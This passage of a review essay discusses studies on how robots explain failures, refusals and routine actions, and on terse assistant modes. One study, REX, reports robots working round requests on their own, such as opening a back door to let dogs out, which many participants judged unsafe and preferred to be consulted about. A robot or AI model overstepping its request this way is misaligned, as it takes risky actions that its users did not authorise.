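Templates can produce clumsy sentences, and one viewer in LeMasurier and colleagues' study asked for a grammatically correct explanation. Das and colleagues compared scripted sentences with ones that a small neural network generated word by word. They trained the network on failures in the simulated kitchen and tested it in a simulated office with different objects.

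On average, the network produced exactly the right sentence about 82 per cent of the time. Some of its mistakes would have mattered to a helper, such as confusing "too far away", which calls for moving the object towards the robot, with "too close to other objects", which calls for moving it away from its neighbours.

The researchers then gave 41 people the scripted explanations, explanations generated by the best version of the network, or no explanation. People who got scripted explanations and people who got generated ones did not differ significantly in how well they named the cause or chose the remedy. This is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good, because each group had only 12 to 15 people. The network had also learned to reproduce the scripted sentences, so the experiment mainly tested whether the network picked the right one. The experiment can't show whether people understand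 freer wording better.

LeMasurier and colleagues planned to compare their templates with sentences from a language model, which would certainly improve the grammar. But some viewers misunderstood the empty bin because the message left out the cause, and better wording can't supply a cause that the robot hasn't detected.

### When people had to fix the problem

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people work with a real robot and measured whether they solved its problems. Participants took objects out of baskets and put them on a table, and a two-armed Baxter robot moved them to a shelf. Over four rounds of four objects each, the researchers arranged for the robot to fail with nine of the sixteen objects and did not tell participants to expect this.

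Baxter might be unable to pick up an object that didn't fit in its gripper, and the person then had to hand it over. It might also be unable to carry an object that was too heavy, or to place one that belonged on the lower shelf, which its arm couldn't reach. In the last two cases, the person had to take the object and put it on the shelf themselves.

Baxter always shook its head and acted out the failure, then gave a short, medium or full explanation. For an object that belonged on the lower shelf, the short explanation was "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me." The medium one added that the shelf was out of the arm's reach. The full one also said that the robot could carry the object, and asked the person to put it "on the shelf location that is out of my reach".

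In the first round, when an object didn't fit in the gripper, everyone who heard a short or full explanation solved the problem. They could see the robot fumbling with the object, and holding it out was the obvious thing to do. When the robot couldn't place an object on the lower shelf, only 2 of the 11 people who heard the short explanation succeeded, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the full one. Khanna and colleagues think many of the others understood that the robot couldn't place the object but put it on the upper shelf instead.

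The researchers conclude that detail helps when people can't work out the solution by looking. This fits the results, but the detail that helped may have been the instruction rather than the cause. Both the medium and full explanations gave the cause, yet in the later rounds only 4 or 5 of the 11 people who always heard the medium one put the object on the right shelf, compared with 8 of the 11 who always heard the full one. The full explanation also specified where to put the object, which was probably the most useful difference. A robot that knows the solution might do just as well with "Please put it on the lower shelf."

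More detail didn't always help. When an object was too heavy, 9 of 11 people succeeded after the short explanation, 6 of 11 after the medium one and 32 of 33 after the full one. The drop from short to medium is only three people, but those who heard the medium explanation also took significantly longer. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people if it doesn't point to a solution. Their design paper, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023), shows that the instruction changed here too, as only the full version told people to put the heavy object on the shelf after taking it.

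After the first round, participants were about equally satisfied with all three levels of explanation, although most of those given the short one ended up with an object in the wrong place. They could not have known that a better explanation existed, and many may have thought they had solved the problem. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have concluded that the level of detail made no difference.

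### Shrinking explanations

A robot that gives the same full explanation every time it encounters a heavy box will soon become tiresome. Khanna and colleagues therefore tested whether a robot could explain a problem fully once and say less when the problem recurred. Three groups heard the same level of explanation in every round. For a fourth group, the explanations shrank from full to medium to short to none. A fifth group heard a full explanation in the first round and short ones after that.

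The lower shelf was again the hardest problem. The paper's table labels for the last two rounds appear to be swapped, so the numbers below follow its text.

| Explanations over the four rounds | Solved in round 3 | Solved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Always medium | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Always full | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Full, medium, short, none | 5 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
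| Full, short, short, short | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

In the third round, a short explanation seemed to work better for people who had heard a full one before. Those who had gone straight from full to short explanations also solved the problem faster than those who had heard only short ones. People apparently remembered some of what the robot had told them. But when the explanations stopped in the fourth round, success fell to 2 of 11, the same as in the group that had always heard short explanations.

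Khanna and colleagues conclude that shrinking explanations work about as well as full ones. The fourth round makes this doubtful, because even the group that still heard short explanations solved the problem half as often as the group that heard full ones. With 11 people in a group, a gap of four people could be chance, but groups this small can also fail to show a real difference. A safer design would shorten the explanation only after the person has solved the problem, and lengthen it again if they get it wrong. The researchers also suggest taking people's earlier success into account.

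### Wanting an explanation

People nearly always say they want an explanation for a failure. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people a video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach, which the viewers didn't know. They asked why the viewers would want the robot to explain itself, and 353 answered. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and kept moving its arm towards it. It shook its head in half of the versions.

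Viewers wanted an explanation in all six versions, even when the robot was visibly reaching for the cup. The most common reason, which 98 people gave, was that the robot had not done what they expected. Another 82 wanted to know whether it could do the task and would do it correctly. Only 43 mentioned fixing the robot or getting it fixed, and 21 mentioned correcting their own behaviour so the robot would work.

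The wish to understand was widespread, but only a minority of viewers said they wanted to use the explanation to solve the problem. None of them heard an explanation, so the study can't show whether one would have satisfied them or helped them get the cup. It also covers only failures, so it can't show whether people want a robot to talk when nothing has gone wrong.

The study shows a risk in replacing words with gestures. Viewers found the arm movements unclear and thought the robot was disobeying when it shook its head, though in fact it couldn't reach the cup. This confusion matters because a robot that can't do a task calls for a different response from one that won't.

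Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, compared speech with other signals in an in-person study of 24 participants. The robot explained its failures with head movements, either alone or combined with arm movements, projected images or speech (Ngo's thesis, *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, 2024). It failed because an object was out of reach or the wrong size, or because its grasp or perception failed.

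Participants preferred speech because it resembled human communication, and projected images did about as well as the other silent signals. But an explanation can sound human without being easy to act on. A projected arrow pointing to the lower shelf might have helped Baxter's partners more than a polite sentence that didn't mention the shelf.

Explanations for a failure or refusal often include an apology, but it may not help. *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024) compared six types of explanation for a robot's navigation decisions. Explanations based on constraints generally received high ratings, while apologetic ones did poorly on all six measures, which included trust, likeability and understandability. One likely reason is that people can't tell from "Sorry" alone whether to move out of the way. These ratings don't show whether people helped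 the robot any faster.

### When the robot solves the problem itself

Sometimes a robot can work around the problem without help, but it then has to explain why it didn't do what the user asked. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024), a pair of studies on combining repairs with explanations, describes a user who tells a robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Someone else in the household is painting the counter and has told the robot to keep off it, so the robot puts the groceries on the table. A user who doesn't know about the paint will think the robot misheard.

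The researchers gave 162 people online one of six stories like this, in four versions. They then asked whether the robot's action was appropriate and whether its explanation was helpful.

| What the robot did | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, stating only the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, giving the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
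| Repair, giving the reasons for the conflict and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Once the robot attempted a repair, better explanations made people much more willing to accept the repair. Some also said the explanations taught them what the robot could do and how to word future requests. The percentages are rough, since 13.5 per cent of the answers described the explanation as helpful when the robot hadn't given one. The online study also didn't test a robot that explained the conflict and left the decision to the user, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the repair.

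A good explanation didn't make up for a bad repair. In one story, the user asked the robot to walk the dogs, which it physically couldn't do, so it opened the back door to let them out. In about 65 per cent of the answers about the robot's repairs in this story, people called them inappropriate. They worried that the dogs would run away or somebody would get into the house. In another story, the robot couldn't go into the garden to pick flowers for the dining room, so it took them from the living room, which left the user with another vase to fill.

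Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to talk to a robot about stories that involved risks to safety, risks to privacy, or the risk of more work for the user. Five of the eight people who heard the safety stories wanted the robot to stop and tell them about the problem rather than attempt a repair by itself. People were more willing to let it deal with privacy conflicts alone if they had set the limits beforehand. All the participants were responding to imagined situations.

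### Refusing is different from failing

A robot that can't fetch a sandwich because there is no bread has failed, and its user can fix the problem by buying bread. If the robot could fetch the sandwich but decides not to, it has refused. The user then needs to know whether any change would make the request acceptable.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five questions that a robot should consider before accepting a command:

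- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do this now, given its other goals?
- Does its role oblige it to obey this person?
- Would doing it break a moral or social rule?

A "no" to one of the first three questions is an inability, at least for the moment. The last two give the robot grounds for refusing something it could do. Briggs and Scheutz built their program around a rule for combining them:

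obliged to do X ∧ ¬(permitted not to do X) ⇒ adopt X as a goal

The robot adopts a goal if someone with the right authority wants it achieved and nothing permits the robot to leave it undone. In the paper's example, the robot has that permission only if pursuing the goal might harm anybody, including the robot itself.

In one demonstration, a small Nao humanoid stood at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the command, the program already had the missing support in its memory, so it rejected the goal before trying and objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch the robot. This gave the program an exception to its safety rule, and the robot walked forward when told again.

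The explanation worked here because it told the person which condition was missing, and the person could supply it. But the published rules don't include a test of whether the person can catch the robot or intends to. Without one, a robot could accept a promise that the person won't keep, and fall. The demonstration also had no independent participants, so it shows that the program can carry out such an exchange, but not that explaining refusals helps users in general.

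*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives more cases where the robot's reason determines what the user should do. A nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient is in distress should say so, since the person who asked may only need to wait. If a household robot won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic, rewording the request shouldn't help.

The paper also argues that users should be able to override a robot's objection through a chain of command, which makes the explanation more important. If a robot guide dog refuses to go forward, its blind owner can't see the danger and needs to know what it is before deciding whether to insist. An override is harder to defend when somebody else is in danger.

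A robot that refuses a request can also suggest another way to reach the goal. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse commands, includes a scenario in which a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can say that it is worried about hurting someone, or it can say that the lift is unsafe and offer to bring a dolly. Both replies explain the refusal, but only the second offers the supervisor another way to move the crate. The benchmark asks people to rate such replies for appropriateness, trust, empathy and blame, so it too measures opinions.

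### How to word a refusal

When a robot refuses on moral grounds, its explanation also implies that the person shouldn't have asked. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested how strongly a robot should express this criticism. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. After one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

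Pepper responds with a gentle question or a rebuke. When asked to look in someone's wallet, for example, it either asks, "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" or says, "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Participants rated every combination on scales from 0 to 100, where 50 on the harshness scale meant just right.

The strength of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. The gentle question suited the request for a hint, with an average harshness that probably lay between 49.7 and 57.8. There was some evidence that the same question was too mild for the wallet request, and participants found it too polite, at 66.6 where 50 was ideal. The rebuke was about right for the wallet request but much too harsh for the hint.

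Pepper clearly became less likeable when it was too harsh and rebuked the student who wanted a hint, but not when it was too mild and gently questioned the one who wanted to look in the wallet. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards gentleness. This is good advice for keeping a robot likeable, but the study didn't test whether either reply would stop somebody from looking in the wallet.

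In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) also asked people about effectiveness. Thirty-one participants played a team member who makes improper requests to a Furhat robot while a colleague is out of the room. The requests ranged from playing a harmless prank to revealing the colleague's payment code. The robot answered each request in four styles, and participants rated the answers from 1 to 7.

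| Style | Example | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong." | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Formal | An apology, then a reminder that "we don't ask such things" | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Familiar | "Aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Vague | "What a thing to say." | 3.65 | 4.62 |

People thought that the direct answers, whether blunt or formal, would work better than the hints. They found the formal answer the most appropriate overall, though the blunt one did about as well for the payment code. This complicates the case for Pepper's gentle question, which was also indirect. A robot can apparently refuse both gently and clearly. The formal answer began with an apology, so apologies may be less of a problem when a clear statement follows.

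The participants were in the room with the robot, but they read out requests that the researchers had written, so they were guessing whether a reply would be effective for someone who meant the request. A person who really wanted a colleague's payment code might ask again in different words.

When a request is both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities, the usual advice about explaining failures can backfire. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, give the example of someone who asks Pepper to bring them a colleague's backpack so they can try to guess the password on the laptop inside. Pepper could truthfully reply, "My arm motors are not strong enough for me to carry a backpack." This explains the failure very well, because the person learns exactly what to change. They could take out the laptop and ask Pepper to carry only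 that.

Hanson and colleagues studied which reasons people think a robot should give for refusing a request. They varied how wrong the request was and how far it exceeded the robot's abilities, with examples ranging from pushing an empty cup onto a woman to throwing a cup of hot coffee at her. Based on the replies that participants preferred, the researchers recommend that the robot always give the moral reason and add the physical one only in some situations. If the robot says only that its arm is too weak, the person may reasonably conclude that it would throw the coffee if it could.

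## Does narration help people and robots work together?

Narration can help even when a robot neither fails nor refuses, which is most of the time. Suppose the kitchen robot and its owner are clearing up after dinner, and the robot says, "I'm taking the plates to the dishwasher." That announcement is enough for the owner to keep out of the robot's way and wipe the table instead of reaching for the same plates. If the robot adds, "because everyone has finished eating," the owner can also correct it by explaining that one guest has only gone to answer the phone.

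To find out whether a robot's reasons help people work with it, researchers have to compare a robot that only announces its actions with one that also explains them. If they compare the explaining robot only with a silent one, any gain could come from the announcements or the reasons. They also have to measure how well the work was done, such as the time taken, mistakes made or correct decisions, as well as people's opinions of the robot.

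### Deciding whether to follow a robot's advice

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) provides the best evidence that extra information improves results. In its online game, a person and a simulated scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building and says whether it is safe. The person then decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds. If the person enters a dangerous building without the gear, they die in the game and the team has to start the town again.

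The researchers analysed data from 140 people, who each played three missions with a robot in a session planned to last 90 minutes. Some had a robot that was always right, while 68 had one that sometimes missed gunmen and declared a dangerous building safe because its camera was faulty. Every robot announced its verdict, for example "I think the place is safe." One version added a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment," and another reported what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

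| What the faulty robot said | Missions completed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52.2% | 71.9% |
| Verdict and confidence | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% |

The extra information helped people choose when to overrule the robot, which was wrong about roughly 17 of every 100 buildings. The averages imply that people who heard only the verdict overruled about 7 of those 17 wrong verdicts and about 19 right ones. People who heard the confidence figure overruled about 12 of the wrong verdicts and about 3 right ones.

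The robot's confidence figure was useful because its other sensors still worked when the camera failed. For example, its microphone might pick up a hostile conversation in a building where the camera had detected nobody, and the conflict lowered its confidence. A confidence figure is hardly a reason, but it helped people about as much as the sensor readings did. It would be less useful to whoever had to repair the robot, because it did not identify the broken camera.

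When the robot was always right, the extra information made no significant difference. People who heard confidence figures made slightly fewer correct decisions than those who heard only the verdict (87.8 against 93.4 per cent). The gap may be due to chance, but a robot that reports being 78 per cent sure gives people reason to doubt it when it is right.

### Telling the partner what to do

In the scouting game, the person benefited from being able to overrule the robot. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the robot knows better and the person should give way. A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its camera can then see the exit, but the researchers made the turn in the other direction look shorter. If the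 two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

The robot's planning program describes its partner by two probabilities. One, adaptability, is the chance that the person gives way after such a disagreement. The other, compliance, is the chance that they give way after a spoken command. The researchers estimated compliance in an earlier group of people as

compliance = times the person switched ÷ commands the robot gave

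The program starts from the estimates for that group and revises them based on what its partner does. The robot speaks only when the program predicts that speaking will work better than turning the table again. Someone who gives way at the first disagreement therefore never hears the robot speak. If a person resists both the turning and a command, the robot carries the table their way.

The main experiment, with 151 people, compared a silent robot with one that could give a command and one that could vaguely claim to know best. Two follow-ups, with 52 new people each, tested other wordings.

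| What the robot could say | People who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task." | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task." | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise." | 100% |

The command worked best. The remark about the camera did significantly better than the hesitant claim to know best, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that a reason has to be concrete. But the confident claim, which gives no reason, did nearly as well as the remark about the camera, so much of the improvement may have come from dropping "I think".

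The concrete reason corrected some people's beliefs. One participant had preferred the other direction "before knowing that the robot had a forward facing camera". Someone who knows about the camera could turn the next table the right way without a command, though the study didn't test that.

Participants in this experiment watched video clips of the robot and clicked buttons; they did not lift a real table. The researchers counted how many participants changed direction, but did not measure how long the job took or whether the table hit the door frame. The command's perfect score is an advantage only because the robot was right. If everyone had obeyed the faulty scout, they would have walked into buildings with gunmen inside without their gear.

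### Adding the reason to an announcement

When a robot and a person split a job, the person mostly needs to know which part the robot is doing. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe an experiment by Clair and Matarić (2015) in which a robot and a person worked in the same space, and the robot said things like "I'll take care of X", "you handle X" or "Great". These remarks improved both the team's measured performance and people's opinion of it, although none of them gave a reason.

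Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, compared announcements and reasons directly. Their 72 participants each carried out two simulated rescues of up to ten minutes with a robot on a computer map. They had to find eight victims among the people in the building and bring them out in the right order. There were four versions of the robot:

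- a silent one, which wrote only when it needed help
- one that announced what it was doing and what it had found
- one that added reasons, such as that it had chosen an area because it was the closest unsearched one
- one that gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes

In one rescue, the person and the robot each had four victims to bring out. In the other, they shared responsibility for all eight, and the robot could not carry badly injured adults or tell girls from boys.

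Verhagen and colleagues report that the robot's messages had no significant effect on team performance, a score combining the time left, the number of victims rescued and whether they came out in the right order. Teams with a talking robot tended to do better than teams with a silent one, but teams whose robot gave reasons did little better than teams whose robot only announced its actions.

The messages did change what people knew. The researchers paused each rescue twice and asked eight questions, such as where the robot was and which victims it had found. When the victims were divided up in advance, people with the silent robot answered 18 per cent correctly. Announcements raised this to 42 per cent, and adding reasons raised it only to 47. When the team shared the victims, people scored 56 per cent with the silent robot, 59 with announcements and 71 with reasons, and only those whose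 robot always gave its reasons scored significantly higher than those with the silent one.

The questions favoured people who had read the robot's reasons, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that reasons help in close teamwork. Two of the eight questions asked which victims the robot couldn't carry and which it couldn't identify, and its reasons included both limits. People who had read "because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults" could answer the first of these from memory.

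Even a real gain in knowledge might improve team performance too little to show in the results. In the shared rescue, each extra percentage point on the questions was associated with about 0.27 points of team performance. If the knowledge caused the improvement, the 12-point difference between the reasons and announcements groups would raise performance by about 3 points. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

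People whose robot gave reasons were also more willing than those with the silent robot to let it collect victims they had found themselves. Verhagen and colleagues suspect this was because of one message, in which the robot said it was moving to an area to pick up a particular victim. The message explains the trip, but it helps people divide the work because it also announces the robot's next action, so anyone who reads it can leave that victim to the robot.

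Two smaller studies also failed to show that saying more improves the work. In *Exploratory user study on verbalization of explanations* (Kumar, Parmet and Edan, 2024), people assembled gears with a robot that used a low, medium or high level of explanation. The levels differed in both how much the robot said and whether it justified its actions, so any improvement would have been hard to attribute to the justifications alone. The only significant difference was in trust, between the medium and low levels, so the study gives no firm evidence that explanations improved the assembly.

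In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi tested running commentary with online videos of a robot moving and folding cloth. Viewers put shuffled clips of each task in order and answered questions about what the robot was trying to do. Those who saw short captions such as "Picking the cloth" averaged 7.19 out of 8, compared with 6.63 for those who saw no captions and 5.75 for those who saw longer ones throughout. The paper recommends short explanations, but none of the differences was significant, and some groups had fewer than ten people. The captions also mostly described the robot's actions, so the study provides little evidence on whether explaining a robot's reasons helps.

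### Explaining always, on request or never

Wang, Pynadath and Hill's scout volunteered its reasons. A robot could instead wait until its partner asks, which would spare people explanations they don't need. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared these approaches in a search-and-rescue task built in the video game Minecraft. The 60 participants watched a robot's camera view as it explored a partly collapsed building, and marked victims and structural damage on a paper floor plan. A trained researcher steered the robot and answered participants by text chat with scripted phrases, though they believed the robot was autonomous. Each person completed two 20-minute missions.

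The robot left its planned route eight times per mission, four times because debris blocked the way and four times because a hole in a wall offered a shortcut. One group's robot always explained these changes, and another's explained them only when asked. A third group's robot, when asked why, replied "sorry, I am unable to help you with that."

In pilot tests, most people never asked the robot for information, so the on-request robot explained little. The researchers therefore added a fourth group, who practised starting the conversation with a question during training. These people asked more questions during the missions, but the extra questions were about where the robot was and what it had found, not why it had changed its route.

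The four groups did not differ significantly in how many victims they recorded correctly (p = 0.728) or how accurately they marked the damage (p = 0.136). In pairwise comparisons, people whose robot always explained itself made more accurate maps than people trained to ask questions, but not more accurate maps than people whose robot never explained anything.

The explanations probably made so little difference partly because even the robot that never explained itself announced which room it would search next, so everyone knew enough to follow it on the map. They could also often see the debris or the hole through the robot's camera. The groups also differed in their experience of Minecraft, which may have hidden some benefit of the explanations. People whose robot always explained itself rated their experience at 3.27 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.73 for those who had to ask.

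Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate level of explanation works best. They base this on a regression across all the teams, in which performance rose with the number of explanations and then fell. But they counted only the explanations the robot gave in answer to a "why" question, not the ones it volunteered. People who asked for a moderate number of reasons did better, perhaps because they were paying attention without being lost. The regression therefore doesn't show that giving people that many reasons would improve their work. In their paper on the kitchen robot, Wang and colleagues cite the Minecraft study as showing that well-timed explanations improve team performance, but the comparison between the groups doesn't support this.

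### Counterfactual explanations in a public building

People can plan their own work around a robot only if they can predict what it will do. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, tested whether explanations help with this outside the laboratory. They left ARI, a real humanoid robot, in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, where it tried to get passers-by to talk to it. The robot gave each person it detected a score:

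score = confidence that it has detected the person × how engaged the person seems

The robot scored each person's engagement by how far away they were and whether they and the robot were facing each other. If the highest score passed a threshold, the robot waved at the person with that score and greeted them. Otherwise, it addressed nobody in particular.

People who came up to the robot could take a short test on its tablet. They saw a picture of the robot's last decision, with the people in it labelled, and one of three texts. The first only described the decision: "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The second added a reason, such as "because they were looking at me". The third also included a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking.

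Everyone then answered a multiple-choice question about what the robot would do if someone called Bob were also there. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0. The 92 first-time participants averaged 0.06 with the description alone, 0.23 with the reason, and 0.03 with both the reason and the counterfactual.

Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved people's predictions and that adding the counterfactual cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in or given people the false impression that the robot would rather have talked to somebody else. The finding needs repeating, because the averages differ by no more than 0.2 while individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.9. The researchers' regression was significant, but a simple comparison of those averages would not be.

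This study has the advantage of using a real robot and people who had just interacted with it. But the participants answered only one question and had no task to do with the robot, so better predictions might not have led to better teamwork.

### Why some experiments find a benefit and others don't

| Experiment | Contact with the robot | Did the work go better? | What the reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
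| Wang and colleagues, scouting | Simulated, three missions | Yes, if the robot was faulty | Signs that a verdict might be wrong |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, table carrying | Video clips, two rounds | More people chose the better direction | Where the robot's camera pointed |
| Verhagen and colleagues, rescue | Simulated, up to 20 minutes | No significant effect | Mainly the robot's limits and purposes |
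| Chiou and colleagues, search | Played by a researcher, 40 minutes | No significant effect | Causes often visible on camera |

Reasons improved the work when they gave people information they couldn't see and needed for their next decision. The scout's partner had to choose whether to wear the gear, and couldn't tell from the verdict alone that the sensors disagreed. The person watching the Minecraft robot could often see why it had turned round, and had to record the blocked corridor whether or not the robot explained it.

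Earlier research follows a similar pattern. According to Verhagen and colleagues' review, in most studies where a system assisted a human operator, the operator performed better when the system shared more of its reasoning. Harbers and colleagues (2012) had people and software agents deliver coloured blocks together, and the agents' explanations did not always improve the team's results. An assistant's reasons help the operator judge its advice, but a teammate fetching its own blocks may only need to say which ones it is fetching.

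The same distinction explains a result from driving. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a study by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a semi-autonomous car told its driver either what it was doing, such as braking, or why, such as "There is an obstacle ahead." Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly, while those who heard the reason drove better. A driver can feel the car brake but may not yet have noticed the obstacle, so the result doesn't show that reasons help in general.

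The scouting and table-carrying studies both found gains among people sitting at a computer, who could read a message before choosing what to do. Someone carrying one end of a real table would have to take in the sentence about the camera while keeping their grip and watching the door frame, so a short instruction such as "Turn clockwise" might help them more.

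## When do people want the robot to act without talking?

Antonio Chella, who helped design Pepper's inner speech, conceded in the Guardian in 2021 that self-talk is of little use when someone tells Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to turn off the light. There is nothing to explain, because the person knows why they gave the order and can see whether the light went off.

People give robots plain commands, such as asking for a napkin. When Pipitone and Chella tested this request with the robot Pepper, thinking aloud added 24 seconds and told the user nothing they needed to know. But some commands only look plain. "Turn off the light" is ambiguous in a room with two lamps, and obeying it may be unwelcome if somebody else is reading. A robot will get some of these commands wrong if it always stays silent, but it will waste its owner's time if it also talks through the plain ones.

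### Brief modes for talkative assistants

People give smart speakers plain commands at home every day, and their reactions to the answers show when talk becomes tiresome. Because the speakers don't move, these reactions can't show how people feel about a robot's movements.

Alexa used to say "okay" when it switched on a lamp. GearBrain's *Less is more* reported that Amazon had repeatedly changed its mind about whether Alexa should answer simple commands in words. In March 2018, the company introduced Brief Mode, which replaces the "okay" with a short sound. According to Engadget's *Alexa's 'Brief Mode' makes the digital assistant way less chatty* (2018), some users learned of the change when Alexa turned on a light and said this would be its last spoken confirmation. A TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Alexa's New 'Brief Mode'* said the mode was optional.

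Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, runs on large language models and is more conversational than the old Alexa. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb reported complaints that Alexa+ took 4 to 5 seconds to obey commands such as turning on a light, which the old Alexa had done instantly. Some people repeated the command because they weren't sure the speaker had heard them. Others objected to the assistant's manner. One user quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* wrote, "I don't want an assistant with attitude." BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* reported that some users had gone back to the simpler version.

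Amazon added a "Brief" style to Alexa+ in February 2026, according to Android Authority's *You can now set Alexa Plus to get right to the point* (2026). Amazon says customers had asked for shorter, more direct responses. If a user asks how it is going, Alexa might now reply only "All systems operational," according to GeekWire. GeekWire's reporter welcomed the break from Alexa's "constant chatter".

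Google made similar changes to its home assistant, Gemini for Home. The assistant now confirms an alarm with "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of a detailed explanation, according to Android Central's *Google's Gemini for Home is finally useful enough*. Droid Life reported that Google had also cut up to 1.5 seconds from the time it takes to carry out commands such as "Turn on the kitchen lights." By comparison, Pepper's self-talk added about 24 seconds.

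This evidence doesn't show how many people want a quiet machine. Users who are content with a chatty assistant have little reason to post about it, and Amazon doesn't say how many customers asked for brevity. Amazon also offers a "Sassy" style for people who enjoy banter, so tastes differ. Customers choose a style for each device, so one household could have a terse speaker in the kitchen and a chatty one in the living room.

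Some of the complaints are about delay, not talking. A lamp that takes five seconds to come on is just as slow if the assistant says nothing. But when a robot reasons aloud before it acts, each sentence adds to the delay.

### After which events do people want a reason?

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, compared ordinary success with the situations in which something is odd or wrong. They showed 186 people 16 videos of robots, covering seven kinds of situation:

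- the robot succeeds
- it makes an error
- it is unable to do the task
- it does the task in a poor way, such as by taking a bad path
- it is uncertain, for instance about a location
- it meets unforeseen circumstances
- it violates a social norm, for instance in a conversation

After each video, participants said whether the robot should communicate and how, for example by explaining why it had acted as it did, apologising, or asking for help. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except normal, successful action. The other responses suited far fewer situations. In many scenarios, people valued an explanation more than an apology or a plain statement of what had happened, Wachowiak says in STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a news item from his doctoral training centre.

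The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result. They also tested whether personal traits, such as general attitude towards robots, predicted what people wanted, and found no significant correlations. A designer should therefore pay more attention to what has just happened than to what kind of person is listening.

Participants only imagined the explanations, so the study is weaker evidence of how much explanation people would tolerate. The ratings support silence after routine success, but they don't show how long a remark can be before people would rather not hear it.

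An earlier experiment suggests that people gain little from explanations of behaviour they already understand. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, Stange and Kopp describe an online study in which 97 people watched six videos of a social robot doing surprising things and then heard its explanations. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was already easiest. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem more desirable, but had no significant effect on the desirable ones.

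"Success" is too broad a category for deciding when a robot should keep quiet, though. The kitchen robot that drove to the dishwasher before fetching the cups finished the job without a mistake, but its owner was still puzzled.

### Surprise as a trigger

Wang and colleagues tested whether surprise predicts the wish for an explanation. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected in up to six scenarios. For each one, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself. This produced 120 answers, which fit the equation

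odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

Each extra point of surprise multiplies the odds that somebody wants an explanation by 3.3. One more point would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 77 per cent. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 85 per cent.

The equation also implies that about 42 per cent of people who were not surprised at all would want an explanation. That seems high for a household robot, perhaps because the researchers chose an odd action for every scenario and participants faced no downside to saying yes. The study is better evidence that surprise matters than of how often people want to hear from a robot on an ordinary day.

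Participants also rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
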